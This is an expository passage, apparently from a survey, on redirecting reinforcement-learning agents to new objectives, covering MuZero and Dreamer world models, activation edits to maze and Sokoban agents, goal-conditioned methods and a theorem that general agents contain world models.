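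When the agents behaved as usual, the predictions were very accurate over short stretches and got worse further ahead. Then He and colleagues tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later.

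These errors limited what the search could achieve. To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues replaced the value network's estimates with the results of random play inside the model. They ran the search both with the learned action probabilities and with equal probabilities for all actions. With equal probabilities, the search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much worse than the same search with the true rules, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. He and colleagues conclude that the learned probabilities not only save time but also keep the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate.

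This makes it difficult to redirect MuZero to a new objective. If the search keeps the old action probabilities, it will mostly consider moves that suited the old objective, but if it drops them, it will include sequences of moves for which the model is unreliable. AlphaZero had only the first problem, since its programmed rules are correct for any sequence of moves.

The study is still indirect evidence about new objectives, because He and colleagues changed the policy being evaluated but not the reward. The errors they measured were in predicting the old reward. A model might predict the spacecraft's motion correctly through an unusual manoeuvre and get only the reward wrong, in which case a new reward predictor could fix it. A model might also predict the old reward perfectly but omit information that the new one depends on, like the model without the lamp. Random play is also a crude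 way to evaluate a position, and some of the failed searches might succeed with a value network retrained for the new objective. He and colleagues caution against extending their conclusions to models that learn from additional losses.

### New levels and new tasks

Anand and colleagues tested additional losses of this kind by training MuZero to predict its own future observations or hidden states as well as rewards. This self-supervised training should help if MuZero generalises poorly because its loss lets its model leave out too much.

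Adding extra training losses helped MuZero play new levels of the same games. Procgen is a collection of 16 Atari-like games that generate levels automatically, so the layout and look change while the objective stays the same. After training on 500 levels of each game, ordinary MuZero scored 0.50 on unseen levels, out of a maximum of 1. A similar agent without a model or search scored 0.36. Training MuZero to redraw the screen raised its score to 0.57, and two methods that predict hidden states instead of pixels raised it to 0.63 and 0.64. With only 10 training levels, the extra losses made little difference.

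To test agents on new tasks, the team used Meta-World, the collection of robot-arm tasks that Ahn and colleagues used to study negative transfer. The team trained agents on 10 or 45 tasks and tested them on others, first without retraining and then after 10 million more training steps. The table gives the success rates.

| Training tasks | Agent | No retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
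| 10 | Without a model | 6.8% | 80.1% |
| 10 | MuZero | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| 10 | MuZero, also redraws the screen | 25.0% | 97.5% |
| 45 | Without a model | 10.8% | 78.1% |
| 45 | MuZero | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| 45 | MuZero, also redraws the screen | 18.5% | 81.7% |

Redrawing the screen made almost no difference before retraining. It gave slightly higher success rates at the end of retraining, but no benefit over the retraining period as a whole. Agents with earlier training learned the new tasks faster than agents trained from scratch, though Anand and colleagues describe the transfer as weak.

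They suggest three reasons. The model learned from data collected by agents pursuing the training tasks, so it may be inaccurate elsewhere. The reward-based loss may favour features that suit those tasks, which is the concern about value equivalence. The agents also had to discover the new reward through exploration, which may have been the real bottleneck.

The last explanation seems particularly important for the results without retraining, because MuZero's search was still using rewards and values learned on the old tasks. Even with a perfect model of the arm, the agent could not have determined which object to move or where. The low scores therefore show that these agents could not be redirected without changes, but not that their models lacked the information needed for the new tasks. Testing the model itself requires giving the planner the new reward.

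### Giving Dreamer a new reward

Recent experiments have done this with the Dreamer family of agents. Like MuZero, DreamerV3 learns a world model with hidden states and a reward predictor, but its loss also trains it to reconstruct each observation. It learns a policy and a value function from sequences that the world model generates, a method called training in imagination. The world model is separate enough from the reward predictor and the policy that researchers can keep it and replace them.

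To redirect the agent to a new objective, researchers can label its stored experience with the reward the new function would have given at each step, then train a new reward predictor on these labels. A new policy can then train inside the learned model, without any new experience from the real environment. Papers often call this zero-shot adaptation, though it involves a good deal of training.

Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, tried the procedure in five environments. Four of the environments each had four connected rooms. Two of these environments were seen from above and two in 3D from the agent's viewpoint. The goal was always in the top-right room during training and in the bottom-left room during the test. The fifth environment was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked places, and the test moved those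 places to the other side. DreamerV3 adapted in none of the five environments when its world model stayed frozen. When the team let the whole model change, it adapted only in the smallest four-room environment.

Their own agent adds a component that reads a few chosen facts from the hidden state, such as the agent's coordinates (x, y). The reward then depends only on those facts. In the rooms seen from above,

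P(reward) = P(x = goal's x) × P(y = goal's y)

and changing the goal means changing two numbers. When the training data included the true coordinates, or the boxes' positions in Sokoban, the agent adapted almost immediately in all five environments. It could even plan for new goals by tree search with no further learning, succeeding in 75.6% of attempts. The same search with a perfect simulator succeeded in 79.3%, so most of the remaining failures came from the limited search, not the model.

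DreamerV3's failures are harder to interpret. In Sokoban and the larger rooms seen from above, it had not reliably learned the original task, so it had less skill to redirect. Tamassia and colleagues argue that its hidden states are partly tied to the training reward. However, a version of their own agent that never saw the true coordinates adapted in four of the five environments. That version used the same relabelled experience as DreamerV3, and its world model also learned by reconstructing observations. This suggests that part of DreamerV3's trouble was connecting the new reward to the hidden state, rather than lacking information about the other rooms.

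The added component works only for rewards that depend on the chosen facts. If those facts are coordinates, the agent can take any location as its goal, but the component can't represent a goal such as facing north.

A Dreamer-type model can be a useful starting point if the agent is allowed to train further in the real environment. *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (2026) moved such a model from easier to harder control tasks with the same dynamics, and from harder to easier ones, and reports that the old weights carried over useful knowledge of the dynamics. This is closer to ordinary fine-tuning, since the model kept learning from the new task.

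### Models built before the reward

Another approach keeps the task reward out of the world model. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) let Dreamer agents explore under 24 internal rewards, such as curiosity, which rewards the agent for reaching situations that its model predicts badly. Task rewards trained separate predictors but could not alter the model.

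One test used a simulated two-legged walker that could be given the objective of standing, walking or running. After a million steps of exploration, new policies trained inside the learned model could match or nearly match agents trained directly on each task. Keller and colleagues also compared the explorers with an agent that had gathered its experience while learning to stand. Models built from curiosity-driven exploration had the largest advantage over that agent's model when the new objective was walking or running. An agent that has learned to stand presumably spends most of its time standing, so it collects little data on how legs move at speed.

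These results are much better than DreamerV3's in the four rooms, but the two studies differ in their rewards as well as the source of their data. The walker received some reward at every step for its posture and speed, while the agents in the rooms received none until they reached the goal, so a new reward predictor had far more to learn from in the walker's case.

In Craftax, a game of gathering resources and crafting tools, policies trained only in imagination reached at most 51% of the score of an agent trained on the game's own reward. With 500,000 steps of real practice, the best of the adapted agents scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to match it. This comparison does not count the adapted agent's 5 million steps of exploration. The adapted agent also kept its stored experience, so some of the gain may not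 come from the model's weights.

More training inside the model did not always help. In Craftax, a new policy given 500,000 updates inside the fixed model later learned less well from the real game than one given 5,000. Keller and colleagues think the policy had become committed to the parts of the game that the model already represented well, and so was less able to discover the rest.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, an agent whose world model gained most of its knowledge from unlabelled videos. The agent learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, by training inside this model without practising in the game. This shows that a model can learn a complicated world largely without a reward, but obtaining diamonds is one objective, and switching between objectives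 would be a further test.

A model trained without a task reward can still have gaps. Keller and colleagues also had their agents explore a simulated kitchen with a robot arm, then trained policies in imagination for different objects. One kind of curiosity led to a policy that operated the microwave in every attempt. None of the 24 methods produced a policy that could open the hinged cabinet, and only one succeeded with the bottom burner, in 20% of attempts. The same model could serve one new objective perfectly and another not at all. The cabinet policies probably failed because the agents had rarely or never moved the door while exploring, and a loss that covers the whole image cannot teach a model about events missing from its data.

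## Maze and Sokoban agents redirected by editing their activations

Giving Dreamer a new reward meant training a new reward predictor and a new policy. Researchers have changed the behaviour of maze and Sokoban agents without further training, by overwriting the network's activations while it runs and leaving its weights unchanged. Activations are the intermediate results that each layer computes from the current screen and passes to the next. Both kinds of agent were trained on a single reward, with no programmed planner and no input for a goal. Lake and colleagues expected agents of this type to fail at new goals without retraining.

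### A mouse trained to find cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained the first agent, a mouse in a maze, as part of their research on agents that keep their skill in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) then searched the agent's network for whatever represents the goal.

The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and sees the whole maze as a small image. It learned with PPO over 200 million steps in 100,000 generated mazes. Reaching the cheese gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode. The cheese's position varied between mazes but was always within the 5×5 squares at the top right.

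When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it, sometimes to the top-right corner, and sometimes to neither. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was near the fork or the corner. Straight-line distance seemed to matter as well as the number of steps, although only the number of steps affects how soon the mouse gets its reward.

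About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues picked out by eye 11 channels with high values wherever the cheese was. To test whether the later layers use these values, they copied the 11 channels from one maze into the network while it was processing another. Across 200 mazes, this changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the later layers use these channels, mostly but not only for the position of the cheese.

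### Moving the target

The simplest edit changed one of 32,768 activations, setting it to a high value. This activation was in one of these channels, at the grid position that matches a chosen part of the maze. The mouse then often went to that location and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this works, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and aimed the mouse at every square in turn. The score for a square n steps away is

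(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where p₁ is the probability that the mouse makes the correct first move on the shortest path, p₂ the probability of the correct second move, and so on. In 13×13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

These figures reflect how likely the mouse is to make the correct move at each step of the path, not how likely it is to arrive. If the mouse makes each move of a 20-step path correctly with probability 0.9, the score is 0.9, but the chance of walking the whole path without a mistake is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The mouse would still be very likely to arrive, since it could recover from most mistakes. A mouse that chose at random among its five actions would score 0.2.

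The score fell sharply as the target got farther from the path between the mouse's starting corner and the top-right corner. With edits to seven of the channels, it averaged about 0.9 for squares on that path, less than 0.3 for squares 25 steps away, and about 0.2 for squares 50 steps away. The edits raised the score at every distance, but for distant squares only from near zero to a low value. They also worked less well in larger mazes.

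Real cheese at the target attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit did, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers had not found. But even real cheese often failed to draw the mouse far from its usual path. Copied activations often failed too, and when they came from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually still went to the top right.

### Ignoring the cheese and avoiding it

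A successful edit may have given the mouse a new objective, reaching the chosen square, or it may have left the old objective in place and made the network respond as if the cheese were somewhere else. The mouse would behave the same way in both cases, but only the first would suggest that other objectives could be substituted too.

Another experiment favours the second description. Mini and colleagues ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese and took the difference between the activations. Subtracting this "cheese vector" as the mouse moved through the maze lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork from 0.81 to 0.03. If the vector represented how strongly the mouse was drawn to cheese in general, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more, but adding it had no effect. A vector from one maze also failed in another unless the cheese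 was within about two squares of the same position. Subtracting the vector therefore seems to hide the cheese from the later layers, at least in most mazes.

None of the edits made the mouse avoid the cheese. These mazes have only one path between any two squares, so if the cheese lies on the way to the corner, a mouse that ignores it will still walk into it. A mouse whose objective was to avoid cheese would stop or turn back.

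*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes a related experiment with an agent that receives its goal as an input. The researchers gave one patch of a four-room environment the same internal representation as the goal. The agent often detoured into the patch, even when it went on to reach the real goal. They also gave a whole room the negative of the goal's representation. An edit like this could make the agent avoid a room on the way to its goal, but would not make the agent avoid the goal itself.

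The mouse could be redirected to a new place because its training had required it to find cheese in different places. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of these networks, each with cheese placed in a region of a different size. The two with the smallest regions, a single square and a 2×2 block, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right area. Their training had given them little need to locate the cheese, so they probably had no internal representation of its position to edit.

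### A network that plans without a planner

The second agent plays Sokoban. It has to push four boxes onto four targets on a board with 8×8 usable squares. It can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The usual reward is 1 for each box pushed onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing and −0.1 for every step.

The agent uses a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network has three layers, each with a memory laid out like the board, and runs through all three layers three times before every move. It was trained model-free, like a DQN, and nobody programmed it to search. It still rivals MuZero at Sokoban, and it solves more puzzles when it gets extra time before its first move.

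Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, whether a Sokoban agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether a box would leave it and in which direction. The probes predicted far better from the network's memory than from the board itself. Together, the predictions form routes that connect boxes to targets. The network extends these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes drops a route that turns out to be blocked.

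Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, reported that a similar probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. They also explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, most often at the start of a puzzle, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. The planned route improves faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared, so the agent was evidently using most of them to gain time for planning.

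### Changing the planned route

To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the memory at squares on the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. The network planned the rest of the long route without further edits. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route.

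Taufeeque and colleagues ran a stricter test on difficult standard puzzles, trying to change the direction of individual moves. In a second study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they did not need probes because individual channels already hold the plan, with a separate set for each direction. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will move right.

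| Study | What the edit changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | Agent's route | 90–99% |
| Bush and colleagues | Box's route | 56–81% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | Agent's direction, using a probe | 21% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | Box's direction, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | Agent's direction, using channels | 53% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | Box's direction, using channels | 86% |
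| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | Next move, using channels | 99–99.7% |

(The ranges for Bush and colleagues cover edits to the three layers. The 2024 figures count an edit as successful if it worked for at least one alternative direction. Averaged over directions, the rates were 7% for the agent and 49% for boxes.)

The edits with the highest success rates are the least informative about new objectives. The channels in the last row hold the move that the agent is about to make, so editing them is close to controlling the agent directly. Edits to a box's route are more informative, because the agent has to use its own skill to carry out the changed plan. Random vectors of the same size also produced the long route in up to about a third of attempts, but the results were very uneven. The contrast was clearest in the third layer, where the probe's vectors redirected the box in 81% of attempts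 and random ones in 4%.

Even the successful edits did not change the agent's objective. In the puzzles with two routes, the agent took a detour and still put every box on a target. In the 2024 study, the network resisted edits that would have made the agent push a box into a position from which it could never reach a target. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually returned to a better plan. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that this happened because they had edited the network's memory of only one square, and its memory of the surrounding squares still contained the old plan. The return to a better plan may therefore not be evidence that the network protects its objective against bad plans.

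### Where the Sokoban agent keeps its objective

The 2025 study also explains much of how the network builds its plans. In the direction channels, the early layers raise the values next to boxes and targets. The weights then extend these values one square at a time in the matching direction, so the weights contain part of a model of how moves work. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along the route and erase it. Where two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

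This looks a little like the corridor agent with a map, since the rules for extending a route are separate from the places where routes start and end. That separation suggests that someone could send a box to an ordinary square by making the network register a target there, much as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese. The edits in the table changed routes and moves, so they did not test this.

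Other parts of the objective would be harder to edit. The reward function subtracts 0.1 for each step, but the direction channels contain no such penalty that a programmer could reverse to make the agent favor long solutions. The network favors short routes because they take less time to build and so usually connect a box to a target first. Taufeeque and colleagues could still use this difference in timing to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

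The two studies disagree somewhat about whether the network compares the values of different plans. The first found no sign that it does, though with low confidence, while the second argues that the direction channels work partly like a value function. The second also calls the network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues its own goal by internal reasoning. Even if that is right, the goal is spread over several mechanisms, and only some of them have an obvious place to insert a new target.

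### Turning a new reward into an edit

In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) present a method that starts from a reward instead of a target. They trained agents to cross a small grid with an upper and a lower route, then introduced a preference for one route.

The obvious method, recording activations on runs along each route and adding the difference to the network, fails because the agent sees the same thing at the fork whichever way it is about to go. Its activations there are therefore identical, and their difference is zero. The activations differ only after the fork, when the agent has already chosen, and those differences reflect where the agent is rather than what caused it to go there.

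Policy gradient steering instead works out which change in the activations would have made each action more likely, and weights it by the reward that followed:

v = average of (G − b) × ∇ₕ log π(a | o)

Here π(a | o) is the probability that the network assigned to action a after observing o, and ∇ₕ is the gradient, the direction of change in the activations h that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. G is the reward received afterward under the new objective, and b is a baseline, such as the usual reward. The researchers then add a multiple of v to the activations at every step, and stopping this restores the original agent.

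| Method | Takes upper route when it is preferred | Takes lower route when it is preferred |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43% | 57% |
| Difference in activations | 41% | 52% |
| Policy gradient steering | 82% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 86% | 92% |

One example of each route was enough for nearly the same result. However, the method is close to fine-tuning. It uses the same kind of gradient but takes a single step and stores the result as 32 removable numbers instead of changing 484 weights.

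The new reward can be any rule that scores behaviour, so this method comes closest of these methods to installing a new objective. But the grid agent already took each route about half the time, so the vector only had to make one existing behaviour more common. A chess test was similar, using networks that had learned to predict human moves. Poupart and colleagues fitted a separate vector to puzzles about each of three tactics: forks, pins and skewers. Each vector made the correct move about 1.5 times as likely in its own type of puzzle, and all three together made it about 2.2 times as likely.

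The results in simulated football were mixed. One team that rarely passed went from 6 completed passes per match to about 30. In a wider test, with vectors fitted to each team's own play, a team that already passed often fell from 70 completed passes to 28 with a vector meant to increase passing. The team that shot most fell from 24 shots to 15 with a vector meant to increase shooting. Each figure is an average of five matches that varied widely, so some of these changes may be chance, but the method doesn't work reliably for every team and objective.

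Poupart and colleagues did not try to reverse an agent's original objective. Someone could try this with the maze mouse by fitting a vector with a penalty for reaching the cheese, but the same vector would have to turn the mouse left in one maze and right in another. It could do this only by changing how the later layers respond to the cheese's position. Fitting the vector would also require some recorded runs in which the mouse reaches the cheese and others in which it turns away.

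## Goal-conditioned agents and what they must know

Mini and colleagues had to overwrite the maze mouse's activations to send it to a new square, because its network has no input for a goal. A goal-conditioned agent, by contrast, receives a description of its current goal along with each observation, both during training and afterwards, so a user can change the goal without altering the network. For most of these agents, the goal is a state of the environment to reach, such as a position in a maze or an arrangement of blocks on a table.

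### One value function for many goals

The corridor agent's value function estimated future reward under a single objective, reaching E. A universal value function takes the goal as a second input and estimates the reward for any goal. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, define the value of a situation s for a goal g as

V(s, g) = γᵀ

where γ is the discount and T is the number of steps the agent takes to get from s to g. With γ = 0.9, goal C has a value of 0.9 from B or D and 0.81 from A or E. (The earlier corridor table did not discount the step that enters the goal, so its values were one step higher.) If nothing in the environment is random, the highest possible value gives the length of the shortest path.

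A table would need a separate entry for every pair of situation and goal. A neural network can generalise across goals, much as a DQN generalises across screens, and may give sensible values for places that were never goals in training. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues gave the idea its usual name in *Universal Value Function Approximators* (2015).

In one sense, a goal-conditioned agent still has a fixed reward function, which always rewards it for reaching whatever goal is in the input. But the goal keeps changing during training, so unlike an agent trained on a single reward, it has to use that input to score well.

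### Reusing a failed episode

An agent that receives a reward only at its goal may train for a long time without getting one. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced hindsight relabelling, which treats a failed episode as a successful attempt to reach the place where the agent ended up.

Suppose the corridor agent starts in A with E as its goal and has four steps. It steps left into the wall, then right three times, and runs out of time in D. It has received no reward, so if all its table entries were zero, they stay at zero. Relabelling adds a second copy of the episode with D as the goal:

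| Step | Reward with goal E | Reward with goal D | New entry for goal D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left from A, into the wall | 0 | 0 | 0.729 |
| Right from A | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Right from B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Right from C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

(The last column uses the original corridor rule, working from the last step back to the first and moving each entry all the way to its target.)

The agent can now get from A to D, although it failed at its only task. The same four steps also contain successful trips to B and C, so the algorithm can relabel the steps again with those as goals. A table learns nothing about E from this, but a network may, because D and E are similar inputs and the actions that lead to D mostly lead towards E as well.

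Relabelling is valid because the record of where each action led stays true whatever the goal was. The experiments that gave Dreamer a new reward relied on the same fact.

### Contrastive learning and very deep networks

Contrastive reinforcement learning does without a reward signal. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, used a version with two networks. One turns a situation and an action into a list of numbers, and the other turns a goal into a list of the same length. A score f(s, a, g) measures how close the two lists are. For each recorded moment, the algorithm picks a state gᵢ that the agent reached later in the same episode and mixes it with states from other episodes. The training error is

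−log [ exp f(s, a, gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(s, a, gⱼ) ]

where the sum covers all the candidates. If the true later state scores 2 and two others score 0, the fraction is 0.79 and the error is 0.24. If all three score the same, the fraction is a third and the error is 1.10. To reduce the error, the networks have to learn which states tend to follow from which actions, so the score can serve as a value function. A policy network then learns to choose actions that score highly for the current goal. As in hindsight relabelling, every state the agent reaches provides an example of how to reach it.

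Reinforcement learning networks typically have two to five layers. Wang and colleagues tried up to 64 layers on ten simulated tasks and counted how many of 1,000 time steps the agent spent near its goal. Some of the results:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm pushes an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged "ant" in a big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant in a maze where it must first move away from the goal | 11 | 286 |
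| Humanoid on open ground | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |

Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. With four layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked there upright. In the U-shaped maze, results kept improving up to 1,024 layers, and an agent with 256 layers learned to vault over the wall. The policy network in the largest agent had only 512 layers, because training became unstable with more. Training took about 134 hours with 1,024 layers and three hours with four.

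The deeper networks seem to have learned more about the layout of the mazes. In the maze where the ant must first move away from its goal, the four-layer network gave high scores to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between. The 64-layer network's scores followed the actual route.

Deeper networks also collected better data. Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, which a third network gathered. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the third network was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. Extra capacity therefore could not make up for missing data from places the agent had never explored.

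The deep contrastive agents beat the other goal-conditioned methods on eight of the ten tasks. Extra layers did little or nothing for SAC, with or without hindsight relabelling, so depth alone does not explain the gains. Depth also gave no clear benefit when the agents learned from existing recordings. In two of three such tests, going from four layers to 64 made performance drastically worse.

### Reaching goals from recorded data

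The standard test of learning from recordings is *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 85 datasets from simulated mazes, robot-arm tasks and a drawing game. An agent must learn to reach any state from any other in as few steps as possible, using recordings that have no rewards or task labels. It cannot practise. At test time, it receives five goals per task.

Some datasets contain only short trips of up to four maze cells, so the agent has to join several of them. Others contain almost nothing but random wandering. One maze has teleporters that send the agent to one of three exits at random, and one of the exits is a dead end. The table compares Branch-aware Graph Planning (BGP), from *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), with the best of the six methods that Park and colleagues tested. All the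 figures are success rates for the four-legged ant.

| Maze and recordings | Best in 2024 | BGP |
|---|---|---|
| Giant maze, long trips | 65% | 88% |
| Giant maze, short trips | 2% | 88% |
| Large maze, random wandering | 10% | 97% |
| Teleporter maze, long trips | 53% | 90% |
| Teleporter maze, short trips | 39% | 92% |

The main advance is in the teleporter results. GAS, a 2025 method, had already reached 88% on short trips in the giant maze and 94% on random wandering, but only 39% on both teleporter datasets in the table.

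Teleporters are difficult because a lucky trip looks like a skilful one. If an agent once stepped into a teleporter and came out beside the goal, the recorded route is very short, and a method that learns from successes may learn that the teleporter leads there. Bae and colleagues call this a path mirage. BGP finds the places where recorded trips diverge unpredictably and uses them as landmarks on a map. For each goal, it removes any connection with a branch that ends where the agent can't reach the goal. It then finds the best remaining route and gives the goal-conditioned network one landmark at a time as a temporary goal. When the team replaced these branching connections with ordinary ones that ignore the branches, success in the teleporter maze fell from 91% to 44%.

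BGP therefore owes much of its success to a planner that people programmed. Jeon and Lee got strong results without one by changing how the value function learns. In a world without randomness, the value of a route through a midpoint w is the product of the values of its halves:

V(s, g) = V(s, w) × V(w, g)

In the corridor, the four-step trip from A to E has a value of 0.9⁴, which is the product of the values of its two halves, 0.81 × 0.81. The method repeatedly splits each recorded trip in half until only single steps remain, then learns the values of the shortest pieces first. A 1,000-step trip needs about ten levels of splitting, while ordinary one-step updates would have to pass value back through 1,000 steps, and errors would build up along the way. When Jeon and Lee trained the method on the long pieces first, success in a giant humanoid maze fell from 93% to 18%.

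On five of the hardest OGBench tasks, their agent averaged 64%, compared with 55% for the best earlier method. It succeeded in 87% of attempts at a puzzle where a robot arm must set 24 buttons to a given colour pattern and each press also changes the neighbouring buttons. It succeeded in only 5% of attempts at arranging eight cubes. The product rule also fails in random environments like the teleporter maze, so neither method is best everywhere.

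### Objectives that are not places

A goal-conditioned agent can take on thousands of new goals at once, but a state to reach is a narrow kind of objective. The corridor has five such goals, one for each cell. A reward function that gives each cell either 0 or 1 can already take 32 forms, and reward functions can also use other numbers, or depend on the action as well as the cell. (Agents pretrained without a task reward aim to handle arbitrary reward functions.)

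Several of the Frostbite goals that Lake and colleagues proposed show what is missing:

| Objective | Why no single target state expresses it |
|---|---|
| Survive for as long as possible | It concerns the whole game, and there is no state to arrive at |
| Get as close as possible to 300 points without going over | 290 is a near miss and 310 a failure, but both are simply "not the target" |
| Touch each ice floe exactly once | The same screen can follow from touching a floe once or twice |
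| Reach the furthest unexplored level | Nobody can describe the target in advance |

Even scoring exactly 300 points is awkward to set as a goal. In OGBench a goal is a complete state, so the user would have to choose one screen from the many that show 300 points, and the agent would also try to match the positions of the floes. Wang and colleagues allow a goal to specify only part of the state. If that part were the score, the user could ask for 300, but the agent would have no reason to stop scoring once it reached 300.

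A user can sometimes achieve a different objective by choosing a suitable target. For example, asking the corridor agent to go to A keeps it out of E. This doesn't work for survival in Frostbite, because the floes keep moving and the temperature keeps falling, so no position stays safe.

### New goals and new kinds of goal

An agent that can handle goals it has never met may still be unable to handle a new kind of goal. Wang and colleagues tested whether agents could reach unfamiliar goals by training simulated ants in a U-shaped maze with goals at most 3 units from the start, then giving them goals further away. Agents with four-layer networks reached only the nearest of these, 4 units away, while those with 64 layers sometimes reached the hardest, on the far side of the wall. Training had never paired those starting points with those goals, so the agents must have combined what they had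 learned about shorter trips.

This is real generalisation, but all the goals were positions. The ant could not have been given the goal of avoiding a position or taking a longer route. Other agents accept a wider range of goals, such as the combinations of conditions that XLand agents receive. But a more flexible input does not by itself guarantee generalisation, as Newt's trouble pushing objects with unfamiliar names showed.

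### A theorem about general agents

Reaching many goals seems to require knowing how the world works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. It may remember everything that has happened so far.

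The theorem covers goals more complex than reaching a single state. A basic goal specifies a state or action that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. A user can chain basic goals into a sequence, such as "reach E, then A, then E again", and can give the agent a choice between sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence.

The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy a regret bound:

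P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

Here δ is the failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Let P be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can see the agent's choices for different goals can calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

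√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

A full set of such probabilities is a world model. For P = 0.5, the formula gives these maximum errors:

| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.03 |

Greater goal depth can make up for a high failure rate. Even an agent that is only a tenth as likely to succeed as the best possible one must encode fairly accurate probabilities if it maintains that relative success rate on very deep goals. The error can still be too large for rare events. For P = 0.01, δ = 0 and a depth of 51, the maximum error is 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent may encode nothing useful about that event.

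### How to extract the model

In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. Suppose the corridor is slippery, so that stepping right from B succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the agent in B. The experimenter doesn't know this number and gives the agent a choice of two goals. Both require it to try the step ten times, returning to B after each success. One goal requires at most r successes, and the other requires more than r. The agent must show which goal it has chosen by its first action, for example left for "at most" and right for "more than".

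| r | Chance of at most r | Chance of more than r | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most |

A perfect agent switches at r = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10. The experimenter only needs to see the agent's first action for each r, not the ten tries. An agent with δ = 0.5 could choose wrongly at r = 6 or r = 7, because at those values the worse goal is still more than half as likely to succeed as the better one. It would choose correctly at r = 5 and r = 8, so it could switch anywhere from 6 to 8, giving an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8.

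Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The extracted models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem does not show that the agent uses this knowledge to plan. The agent may leave it unused, just as the corridor agent did not use the information about C in its value table. Someone else could extract the world model and use it to plan for any objective, but that would not show whether the agent itself could pursue an objective outside the kinds of goal it is familiar with.

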